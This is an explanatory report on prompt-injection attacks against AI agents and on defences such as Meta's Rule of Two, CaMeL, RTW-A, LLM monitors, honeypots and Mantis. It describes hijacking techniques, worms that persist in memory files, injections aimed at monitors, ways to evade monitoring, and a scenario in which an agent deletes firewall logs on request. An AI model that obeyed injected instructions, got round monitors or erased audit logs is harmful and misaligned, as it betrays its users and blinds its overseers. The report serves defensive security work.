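*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports newer figures from OpenAI's own test, which rated GPT-6 Sol 99.99% robust against direct injections and 97.13% robust against indirect ones. Because the test is OpenAI's own, the results give little indication of how the model would do on Gray Swan's. They do show that it was more vulnerable to indirect injections, which need no access to the user's side of the conversation.

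### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that stops every attack in a test set of known attacks can still fail against a real attacker, who can study the defence before choosing what to send. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapt in this way and got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic cites their work as a reason not to rely on fixed collections of attacks, since a model may look safe only because it has learned to recognise them.

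Human attackers have since shown the same thing on a large scale. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, much as EchoLeak did. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government bodies that test AI, analysed the results. CAISI, the American body, sees such contests as a unique way to assess security because participants compete to invent new attacks.

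In a more recent example, Trajectory Labs recorded no successful attacks against auto mode with Anthropic's newest models. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. The results are compatible because Rehberger could look for a weakness outside the commissioned test's scenarios.

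Developers have responded by training stronger attackers of their own. OpenAI had already used an AI attacker on its browser agent. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more general attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing. OpenAI wanted it partly because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which could no longer show whether a new model was safer.

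Training a model on more attacks doesn't automatically produce a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks.

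The copy trained on more examples was easier to hijack. At worst, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked these tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups.

The researchers think the attack tools were repeating themselves. For example, a tool that finds it can fool the agent by saying the user's task is already finished will keep using that trick. Both tools were rewarded for variety, but the rewards were based on differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could earn its reward by changing capital letters. A vendor that says it trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks may therefore have used thousands of versions of a few attacks.

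The researchers' alternative, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks worked on PIPETTE-trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded at up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%.

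A filter can do worse on that last measure. PromptGuard, which discards any email or document it considers suspicious, blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did under one attack, but the agent behind it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. If the furniture shop's filter discards an email, the agent never sees the customer's real question.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is hopeful about Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks in 129 browsing scenarios, but it also cites OpenAI's admission that injection may never be fully solved. A single random email is now unlikely to hijack an agent running a current model, but a patient attacker might still succeed, so it still matters what a hijacked agent can do.

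### Reworking the furniture shop's agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assumes that an injection will sometimes succeed. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have no more than two of these three in one session, meaning a run that starts with an empty context window. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or some other reliable check must be in place.

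The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but C includes changing things as well as sending data out. It therefore covers sabotage too.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, and the same changes work for the furniture shop. The table adds two other ways to restrict the shop's agent. An allow-list names the tools an agent may use and blocks the rest.

| Change to the shop's agent | Remaining risk | What the shop gives up |
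|---|---|---|
| It only drafts replies, and an employee sends them (A and B) | She sends a poisoned draft without reading it | Replies at night |
| It can't open the customer database (A and C) | It sends false information or passes on a worm | Answers about particular orders |
| It reads mail only from known suppliers (B and C) | A supplier's own agent is carrying a worm | Customer support |
| It sees only the orders of the customer it is answering (least privilege) | It misuses that customer's data | Jobs that compare several customers |
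| It can only fetch mail, look up orders and reply (tool allow-list) | It puts someone else's order in a reply | Tasks nobody planned for |

Least privilege suits this shop best, provided ordinary code rather than the model identifies the customer. The code should also send each reply to the address on the order. A hijacked agent could then reveal to a customer only what that customer already knows.

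A drafting agent is safe only if the employee reads the drafts. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Meta allows an agent to change its abilities partway through a session. For example, the shop's agent could look up delivery times on suppliers' websites and then, before opening the customer database, lose the ability to send or change anything. The restriction must last for the rest of the session, because a malicious web page may still be in the context window.

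Meta expects an injection to have no meaningful impact on an agent with no private data. That seems too optimistic when agents talk to one another. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can send messages can carry a worm, and the next agent may have private data. ServiceNow's ticket-reading agent similarly used another agent's abilities. A company should therefore apply Meta's rule both to each agent and to every group of agents that can pass each other instructions.

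Allow-lists can fail in a related way, when an attack uses a route nobody thought to restrict. They worked at ambient-code, where a hijacked Claude could have done little more than post a false approval. But EchoLeak sent data out through an approved address, and AgentWorm bypassed OpenClaw's command restrictions, though not its sandbox.

Even a complete list of permitted actions does not restrict their content. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a hijacked agent can still send private data in a plausible message.

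### CaMeL and planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks the data that goes into each action. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how CaMeL works. Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to answer today's delivery questions.

1. A planning model sees only the owner's request. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, with steps to fetch the emails, find the order number in each, look up the order and send its status to the customer.
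2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out the plan and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan requires someone to read an email, a second, quarantined model does so and returns the order number.
4. The interpreter stores that number with tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values going into it and their tags. It then allows or denies the call.

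Suppose an email contains an instruction to send out the whole customer database. The instruction may fully hijack the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value to the interpreter. The plan has no step that exports the database, and nothing in the email can reach the planning model to add one.

The attacker can still tamper with the value. The email might cause the quarantined model to return someone else's order number, and the plan would then send that person's details to the attacker with its steps unchanged. Separating the planner from the reader, an idea that *CaMeLoT* credits to Willison, doesn't prevent this, but the tags can. If only the customer who placed the order may read its record, the policy blocks the reply.

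None of this requires a model to recognise an attack, so cleverer wording doesn't help the attacker get round the rules. But the protection is only as good as the policies. If the shop's policy lets the agent send any order to any customer, it also allows the theft. CaMeL also can't detect whether a customer is lying about a broken table.

These defences make an agent less useful for tasks that no one can plan without reading the untrusted text. A planner can set out the steps for answering delivery questions, which are much the same every time, but not for "do whatever the customer asks", where the next step depends on an email that the planner must not see. The shop could write a separate plan for each kind of request, but some emails would fit none of them, and the agent would have to leave those to an employee. Strict policies would also block some legitimate replies.

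*Operationalizing CaMeL* also points out that it is hard to prove in advance where data will go when a plan is written in Python. Python determines the types of values only while a program runs, lets errors redirect the program, and allows code to inspect and alter itself. *CaMeLoT* tries to check plans before they run by adding temporal logic, a formal way to state which events must happen before or after others.

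A practical advantage of CaMeL is that a company can use it with a model it can't retrain. Microsoft has also developed a defence that controls the flow of information, called FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection deterministically, so, like CaMeL, it is meant to work regardless of how likely the model is to refuse.

### RTW-A and the worm in the to-do file

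A worm has to outlast a single request, usually by saving itself somewhere. Zha and Wang designed RTW-A to block the steps that bring saved text back into action. They write the dangerous sequence as

W^τ(f, t_w) ≺ R^↑(f, t_r) ≺ A^H(t_a),

where ≺ means "comes before". Suppose the shop's agent reads a malicious email on Monday and copies part of it into its to-do file, f. This is W^τ, a tainted write, at time t_w. At the next heartbeat, the software loads the file into the model's context window. This is R^↑, an exposed read. The model then takes the text for a task and emails it to the timber supplier, which is A^H, a high-risk action. Running commands, changing permissions and writing to files that load automatically are also high-risk.

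The agent is supposed to write to its to-do file, read it and send email, and the worm uses only these actions. Ordinary permissions therefore can't block the worm without also blocking normal work.

RTW-A instead keeps track of where text came from. The runtime, the software that operates the agent, labels outside content as tainted, along with anything the model writes after reading it. The main rule is

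Tainted(f) ∧ R^↑(f) ∧ HighCap ⇒ deny.

The runtime won't load a tainted file into the model's context while the model can take high-risk actions. An ordinary program can still check the file and report, for example, that its format is valid, because that doesn't expose the model to the file's text.

This rule can't help with a new email, which the agent has to read to do its job. The runtime therefore lets the model read it, marks the model as contaminated and removes its high-risk abilities. The model can still summarise and classify, but only a context reset or a check outside the model can restore those abilities.

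Two further rules protect what the agent loads automatically. The agent can't edit the files that define its identity and policies, a restriction that would have kept AgentWorm's text out of AGENTS.md. New memories go into a waiting area, and the runtime promotes them only if they fit a set format, come from an allowed source, and have limited scope, authority and lifetime. For example, "Customer prefers morning deliveries" could pass, but "Copy all invoices to this address" could not, because it is an instruction for the future.

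Under the No Persistent Worm Propagation theorem, attacker-controlled content cannot complete the sequence across any chain of agents or stored files if the runtime controls every exposed read, keeps the taint labels and removes high-risk abilities from contaminated models. The proof has two cases. If tainted text comes back from a file, the runtime refuses to load it, so the sequence stops at R^↑. If the text arrives from outside for the first time, the model reads it but loses its high-risk abilities, so the sequence stops at A^H.

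The proof is short because it assumes a lot. The runtime must see every exposed read and every high-risk action. Labels must stay with a file across sessions, even if the file is renamed. The system must start from a verified clean state, and the model must never be able to remove a label. Everything a contaminated model writes must count as tainted, even if it is harmless.

These premises would be easy to break by accident. If an employee pastes a paragraph from a customer's email into a trusted file, the file may carry no taint label, and the theorem gives no protection against content that enters without one. An agent with a command line might change a file through a program that the runtime doesn't monitor. Zha and Wang say that such systems would need extra controls in the operating system or a container.

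The theorem also doesn't cover an attack that finishes within one session, because the agent never writes anything to a file and reads it back. For example, a stranger's email could make the shop's agent reply at once with customers' addresses. Removing high-risk abilities should still stop that reply, since sending email is one of them. But a contaminated model could give the owner a false summary, because RTW-A treats summarising as low-risk.

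Human approval is another gap in the proof, which assumes that the runtime always denies a high-risk action by a contaminated model. Elsewhere, the design lets the runtime ask for approval instead. A shop that chose this option would again be relying on a tired employee's judgement.

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of their three frameworks. It blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated, and they report no disruption to legitimate work. Their preprint doesn't include the number of trials, and they leave measurements of delay for later. They built the attacks before the defence, so the test doesn't show how well RTW-A would work against an adaptive attacker looking for an unlabelled route, the kind of attacker Nasr and colleagues recommend testing against.

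The claim about legitimate work also depends on the agent. The restrictions might rarely affect an assistant that mostly follows its owner's instructions. The furniture shop's agent reads a stranger's email at the start of almost every task, so it would be contaminated nearly all the time and unable to reply. The shop could use ordinary code to extract an order number and fill in a standard answer, but an employee would have to send any less predictable reply.

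### What an agent's identity proves

RTW-A treats every message from another agent as untrusted. A business would often prefer to trust the agents of known partners, as the shop does in the version that reads only suppliers' mail. It then needs authentication to confirm that a message really comes from the supplier. For example, each agent can sign its messages with a secret cryptographic key.

Signing messages would defeat the impostors that Microsoft's red team used, which gave a coordinating agent a false identity. It wouldn't stop a worm, because if a malicious email hijacks the supplier's agent, that agent still has its real key and signs the infected message correctly. In the AgentWorm trials, Alice was using its real identity when it persuaded Bob to edit its manual.

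According to OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. Security teams must also verify who the agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted limits.

ServiceNow's agents would have passed an identity check but failed this stricter one, because they used an administrator's rights to carry out a low-privileged user's instructions. Checking the request against the rights of the ticket's author would have blocked the copying of the confidential text. CaMeL does something similar when it records the source of each value.

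This check is much harder between companies. The furniture shop can verify the supplier's signature, but it can't see which emails the supplier's agent read before writing the message. The shop can still limit what it accepts from a verified partner. For example, it could accept only delivery dates and invoice numbers from the supplier's agent, and use ordinary code to check that each field contains nothing else. An infected agent could then still send a wrong date, but the message would have no field that could carry a worm.

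## Monitoring and automatic response

Even a tightly restricted agent can misuse the permissions it still has, so the furniture shop also needs a monitor, which is software that looks for signs of an attack while the agent works. A monitor may be an ordinary program with fixed rules, a language model, or a combination. Some monitors only raise an alarm, while others act without waiting for a person.

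### What a monitor can watch

| Monitoring point | Stage it reveals | Warning sign at the shop | How an attacker might avoid notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The payload arrives | An email gives the agent orders | Word the email as ordinary business |
| Memory and configuration files | The payload becomes permanent | The agent copies a stranger's text into its to-do file | Finish the attack in one session |
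| Tool calls | The hijacked agent acts | The agent looks up 4,000 customers to answer one email | Take a few records at a time |
| Messages between agents | The payload spreads | The agent sends one odd paragraph to five suppliers | Have each agent reword the text |
| Outbound connections | Data leaves | The agent contacts a website it has never used | Use an approved address |

An alarm at the first of these points leaves the most time to respond, but whether it goes off depends heavily on the attacker's wording, as EchoLeak showed. Later signs are often clearer. An agent that edits its own standing instructions just after reading a stranger's message is suspicious however the message is worded. But once data is leaving, a monitor has to cut the connection automatically, because nobody can recall the data afterwards.

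The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies running agents also keep audit logs so they can investigate incidents. Logs are especially useful for investigating attacks on an agent's memory, the subject of *Hidden in Memory* (2026), because the planted text may have no effect until long after it arrives.

Two scenarios in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) show how logs can fail. In one, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's excessive permissions to approve payments, and the log shows a trusted agent doing its usual job. In the other, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The shop should therefore keep its log where the agent can't change it, and record which email led to each action.

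### Datadog's two-stage reviewer

BewAIre, the AI code reviewer that caught hackerbot-claw within seconds, monitors inputs. Datadog runs it on nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet et al.) explains how it works.

A cheap model first reads each change and labels it suspicious or benign. A stronger model then investigates only the suspicious changes, using tools. It can read the project's history, look up the contributor's account and check any outside software the change would add. It can also check whether someone added suspicious code and then removed it to hide it from the final version. When hackerbot-claw attacked, the first model spotted the command in the file name, and the second found that the account was seven days old and had no followers.

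Datadog tested the system on 690 code changes. Adding the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to none. Those percentages correspond to 18 errors before and one after, so each version seems to have missed one attack. The second stage reviews only the changes that the first flags, so it can clear harmless changes but can't catch an attack that the first stage missed.

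Datadog therefore made the first stage more likely to flag a change as suspicious. The cheap model in that stage had been accepting web addresses that resembled Datadog's own, so an ordinary program now compares every address with a list of likely imitations before the model reads the change.

BewAIre also scans whole software packages. These are often too long for a model to read at once, so the investigating model gets a map of the package and opens only the files it needs. BewAIre detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages in tests. Doutre and colleagues call the false-alarm rate on harmless packages low but give no figure. They estimate that scanning a median-sized package costs 2.5 cents, assuming the first stage clears 95% of packages.

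When attackers compromised a JavaScript package called node-ipc in May, BewAIre detected it within five minutes. Datadog published the finding to customers less than 50 minutes later. Its researchers check such findings by hand, which probably explains some of the delay.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters at this volume. Seventeen false alarms in 690 changes is about 2.5%, or nearly 250 a week at Datadog. The two-stage version had none, but a test of this size can't rule out a small rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 690 harmless changes is

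(1 − p)⁶⁹⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.43%. The test is therefore compatible with as many as 43 false alarms a week. A security team can dismiss 43 alarms, but few companies would accept 43 automatic shutdowns.

### Alerting, blocking and containment

An alert notifies a person that something looks wrong. Blocking stops a particular action before it happens. Containment limits how far an attacker can get after an action has succeeded. BewAIre only issues alerts, which go to Datadog's incident team when it classifies something as malicious. The limits on Datadog's workflow were a form of containment.

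According to Hamsen and colleagues, Datadog's team asks after such an alert which secrets the workflow could reach, what permissions its token had, and whether the attacker could have changed the project's code or releases. A company can answer all of these questions before an attack, and the answers help it decide which responses are safe to automate.

| Automatic response | What it can stop | Cost of a false alarm | How to undo it |
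|---|---|---|---|
| Block an unknown destination | Theft, or a download of the attacker's code | One request fails | Allow the request |
| Limit the rate of actions | Bulk theft or rapid spread | Work slows down | Lift the limit |
| Suspend a credential | Use of stolen access | Everything that relies on it stops | Restore it |
| Delete a credential | Use of stolen access | Everything that relies on it stops | Issue a new one and update every program that used the old one |
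| Isolate one agent | Spread from that agent | Its work waits | Reconnect it |
| Stop the whole fleet | Spread from agents nobody has identified | All the agents' work stops, some of it half done | Restart the agents and repair unfinished tasks |
| Erase an agent's memory | A payload that survives restarts | Useful records disappear | Restore a backup, if there is one |

Whether the company can undo a response should largely decide whether the response needs approval. Suppose an alarm goes off at the furniture shop at three in the morning. Let q be the chance that the attack is real, H the harm that waiting until nine would allow, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Assuming the response would prevent all the harm, acting at once is better on average if

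qH > (1 − q)C.

If the alarm has a one-in-ten chance of being real and a theft would cost £20,000, waiting has an expected cost of £2,000. Pausing the agent overnight might cost £200 in late replies, so the expected cost of pausing it needlessly is 0.9 × £200, or £180. The shop should therefore pause the agent even though the alarm is probably false. But if the response were to erase order records that would cost £30,000 to rebuild, the expected cost of a mistake would be £27,000, and the shop should wait for a person.

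Some responses are easy to undo but may only delay an attack. In the earlier worm calculation, each infected agent contacted three others and infected an average of 1.89 of them. If a monitor let each agent contact only one new recipient until a person had checked that agent, the average would fall to 0.63 and the outbreak would die out after reaching fewer than three agents on average. A limit of one new recipient an hour would only slow the worm, because each infected agent would still contact the other two later.

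Stopping the fleet has a similar weakness, because a worm like AgentWorm survives restarts. If the shop turns its agents back on without checking the files they load at the start of a session, the worm resumes.

### The case for responding at machine speed

PYMNTS, a news site about payments, describes an ideal response in which a defensive AI detects an abnormal pattern, tightens controls and pauses some transactions, and the attack ends before an analyst looks at the screen. The argument for automatic response is strongest where the harm takes seconds, as it did at Datadog.

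Automatic responses can cut off an attacker in under a second. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a defence that relies on honeypots, fake systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch. In a scripted test on Google Cloud, an attacking program with a valid access token logged in to a honeypot. This triggered an alert that made a gateway cut off the program's access to a set of records. The gateway refused the program's next request 303 milliseconds after the login began, while a legitimate program on the same network completed all 100 of its requests. The 303-millisecond figure comes from a single run, though an earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds.

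Ghifiardi also measured how much the traps added to ordinary security, and found that they identified the attacker but weren't needed to prevent the theft. A small language model attacked a service that leaked a real key, and it stole the records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model failed in all 20. When Ghifiardi instead replaced the leaked key with a fake one, the model again failed every time, and the gateway cut it off in 19 sessions.

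An automatic response can also redirect an attacker to a decoy. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), once a router confirmed an attack, it sent all of that attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the website. The attacking agent, ARTEX, never compromised the real site in runs with this defence, and in about half of them it broke into the copy. It also reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. Requests still reach the real site until the router confirms an attack, so an attack that needs only one request could succeed.

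### False alarms and deliberate triggers

PYMNTS notes that defensive systems trained on poor data may raise too many false alarms. Agents also create a new kind of false alarm, because a honeypot relies on legitimate users not touching it. A human employee who had the correct key might not look for another, but in one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent with the correct key in its instructions fetched the page with the fake key, used that one instead and lost its access.

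Ghifiardi's gateway restores access after 15 minutes, so the mistake was temporary. Ghifiardi recommends treating contact with a trap as strong but not conclusive evidence, and keeping the response narrow and reversible. This seems right, although one error by a 4-billion-parameter model is little evidence of how often better agents would make the same mistake.

An attacker might also set off the response on purpose. A rival of the furniture shop could send it obviously malicious emails all day, so that the monitor keeps pausing the agent. The rival would steal nothing, but the shop would stop answering customers.

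Ghifiardi tested some simple versions of this, and the gateway rejected a forged alert from the attacker's machine, an alert with an invalid signature and a repeat of a genuine alert. These checks prevent an attacker from faking an alert, but not from causing a real one in another agent's name. A legitimate agent took the bait without any encouragement, so an injected instruction could presumably make one do it. Ghifiardi adds that blocking a network address can cut off innocent clients that share it.

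The best solution is to direct the response at whatever the evidence implicates. A malicious email is evidence against its sender, so the shop's monitor should set the email aside and limit that sender while the agent keeps answering everyone else. If the agent then tries to contact an unknown website, that is evidence against the agent, and it makes sense to isolate the agent. This approach makes it harder for an attacker to shut the agent down with one email, though an attacker could still flood the shop from many addresses.

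### Monitors that read the attacker's text

A monitor built on a language model may have to read the payload, so an attacker can include instructions aimed at the monitor as well as the agent. For example, an attacker could add a comment to malicious code saying that Datadog's security team has already approved it. In BewAIre, the cheap first stage is the better target because a change it labels benign never reaches the stronger model. Cheap models also tend to be easier to hijack. Hamsen and colleagues cite a 58.4% chance of a successful injection within ten attempts for Claude Haiku 4.5, far higher than for the larger Opus 4.6. Those figures are for agents rather than code reviewers, and Datadog doesn't report testing BewAIre itself against injections.

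*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment in which an AI attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, revising its injections over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret in their instructions, although Claude lasted longer. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked the model's output before anyone received it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

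The models in this test were guarding their own secrets, not monitoring another agent, but a monitor that reads hostile text is vulnerable to the same kind of persuasion. The ordinary code only had to search answers for known secrets, which is much simpler than judging whether a payment is suspicious.

A company can reduce the risk by hiding hostile text from the monitor, as Anthropic does in auto mode. It can also use a different model for the monitor, since Jain and colleagues found that attacks that succeeded against one model seldom worked on another.

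The company should also limit what a hijacked monitor can do. Hamsen and colleagues advise treating a model's output as untrusted, and their sample workflow accepts only one of three fixed words from the model. The company could apply the same rule to a monitor, letting it add restrictions but not remove those set by other controls. An attacker who deceived the monitor could then keep it from responding but could not gain new permissions.

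### Injections aimed at attacking agents

Attacking agents also have to read untrusted text from the systems they attack, and a target can exploit this. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) demonstrated such an attack on CAI, an open-source agent that security professionals use to look for flaws in other systems. The researchers had CAI examine a malicious web server whose page presented an encoded command as evidence of a vulnerability. CAI decoded the command and prepared to run it, which would have given the server's owner control of the tester's computer. The researchers intercepted the command at that point.

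Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) worked. The attacks took about 20 seconds on average. They also report a success rate of 100%, but this means only that each version worked at least once. CAI had marked the server's text as data, but they think the marking led the model to treat the text as trustworthy.

They then added a sandbox, filters for suspicious patterns, a block on certain scripts and a check by a language model. None of the 140 repeated attempts succeeded. But they had designed the defences against these attacks, and they warn that new model abilities could make it possible to bypass them. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI.

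Mantis, described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), uses prompt injection to defend a server against AI agents. It adds a decoy, such as a file server that lets anyone log in or a web page with an obvious flaw. When an agent exploits the decoy, which is good evidence that the agent is hostile, Mantis puts an injection in the decoy's reply, in a form that a person looking at the screen wouldn't see.

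The defender uses the injection in one of two ways. In the "tarpit", it sends the agent through an endless tree of fake folders. Listing thousands of folders at a time also raises the attacker's bill, since AI companies charge by the token. In the "counterstrike", it gets the agent to open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

The researchers tested Mantis against three attacking agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose three very easy targets because the agents might have failed on harder ones even without Mantis. The agents broke in at least 90% of the time in most set-ups when Mantis was absent, but less than 3% of the time when it was present. Mantis achieved its own aim about 95% of the time. It failed mainly when an agent made a mistake while attacking the decoy, gave up and moved on to the real service without receiving the injection.

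### What newer attackers resist

The Mantis results are from 2024, and attackers have changed since. Developers increasingly train models and build the surrounding software to resist injections, according to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026). Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys, and *Rouxii* (2026) describes an agent with instructions for doing so. *Say Shibboleth* reports that this agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time with the instructions and 19% without them. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), agents used their suspicions about decoys to decide which machines to skip, so that they spent their limited budget on real ones.

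The Mantis researchers expected attackers to adapt, but thought that adapting would often require human involvement, making attacks slower and more expensive. *Rouxii* weakens that argument, because much of the adaptation it describes came from a set of written clues.

Pasquini and Reworr's team propose traps that need no injection. For example, a fake service might require a written explanation before it hands over a password. The attacking agent writes one to get the password, and the defender studies the style. Using this method and asking for the model's name as part of a technical handshake, the researchers identified the right model among 15 about 90% of the time. They also identified the software around the model, from four candidates, 92% of the time. A trap like this might have helped to check hackerbot-claw's claim that it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, but it wouldn't have stopped the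 attack.

The counterstrike may also be illegal. The Mantis researchers acknowledge the legal and ethical difficulties of hacking back and kept their tests to isolated machines. *Say Shibboleth* calls such methods "not generally applicable" for the same reason. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers and has no exception for victims who strike back. A defender could argue that the attacker's own agent opened the connection, but the defender had tricked it into doing so.

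Even where the law allowed it, a counterstrike could easily hit the wrong party. If a worm spread from the furniture shop to its timber supplier, the machine attacking the supplier would belong to the shop. An automatic counterstrike in July 2026 might have given Hugging Face control of machines at OpenAI, or of machines belonging to another victim that the attack had passed through. The tarpit avoids most of this problem because it wastes the attacker's time on the defender's own server.

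### Automated patching

A monitor can stop an attack without removing the flaw that let it in. DARPA, which ran the 2016 contest between automated hacking systems, later tested automatic patching in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams competed in the August 2025 final with systems that combined language models with older methods. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the flaws planted by the organisers in widely used open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11.

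Those results show that software can write working repairs without human help, at least in a contest that defines what counts as a working repair. A company still has to find every machine that needs the patch and install it without breaking anything. Cogent Security sells agents for this work, which rank flaws by urgency and start repairs through a customer's existing ticketing and patching systems. Cogent claims that its customers now fix their most serious flaws 97% faster, according to PYMNTS, which doesn't say how long the repairs took before.

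Faster patching carries a risk, because an attacker can hide malicious code in an update. A company that installed every update immediately would have received the altered version of Cline. Waiting a day would have avoided it, but would also have left real flaws open for a day longer. Scanning packages as BewAIre does can shorten the wait. It also helps to install an update on a few machines first and keep the old version ready, so the company can reverse a bad update.

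Patching also comes too late for flaws that attackers find first. McKerchar therefore recommends blocking the techniques that exploits have in common rather than racing to fix each flaw, since the same control can then catch attacks on both known and unknown flaws. New Zealand's cyber security agency likewise calls effective security controls the best line of defence as AI finds more flaws (NCSC-NZ, *Frontier AI*, 2026).

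### What official bodies advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the US cyber security agency, published joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). The scenarios about misleading and deleted logs come from this guidance. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature (quoted by TinyFish). Under this advice, the furniture shop probably shouldn't let an agent that reads strangers' email open its full customer database.

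Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on the day-to-day operation of AI agents on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* adds that organisations should log what agents do, make each action traceable to a particular system or user, and be able to shut agents down quickly. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance.

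NIST, the US standards agency, set out more general principles in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, before agents were in wide use. Under the framework, organisations should define and document human oversight and assign responsibility for shutting down systems that don't behave as intended, but they can decide how quickly a shutdown must happen.

These bodies all want people to stay in charge but give them different roles. The joint guidance relies mainly on people's decisions about an agent's tasks and permissions before it starts work. The NCSC's shutdown advice requires a person or program to act while the agent is running. Britain's AI Security Institute gives people a still larger role. According to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, the institute's report attributes the limited damage in a test to human review and good security practice, and describes human vigilance as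 more important than technical barriers when agents are more capable.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved an obviously dangerous command. The claim and the experiment may concern different kinds of review, since investigating one strange event differs from approving prompts all day. But an investigator still has to understand what the agents are doing, which OpenAI's incident responders did not before the Hugging Face break-in.
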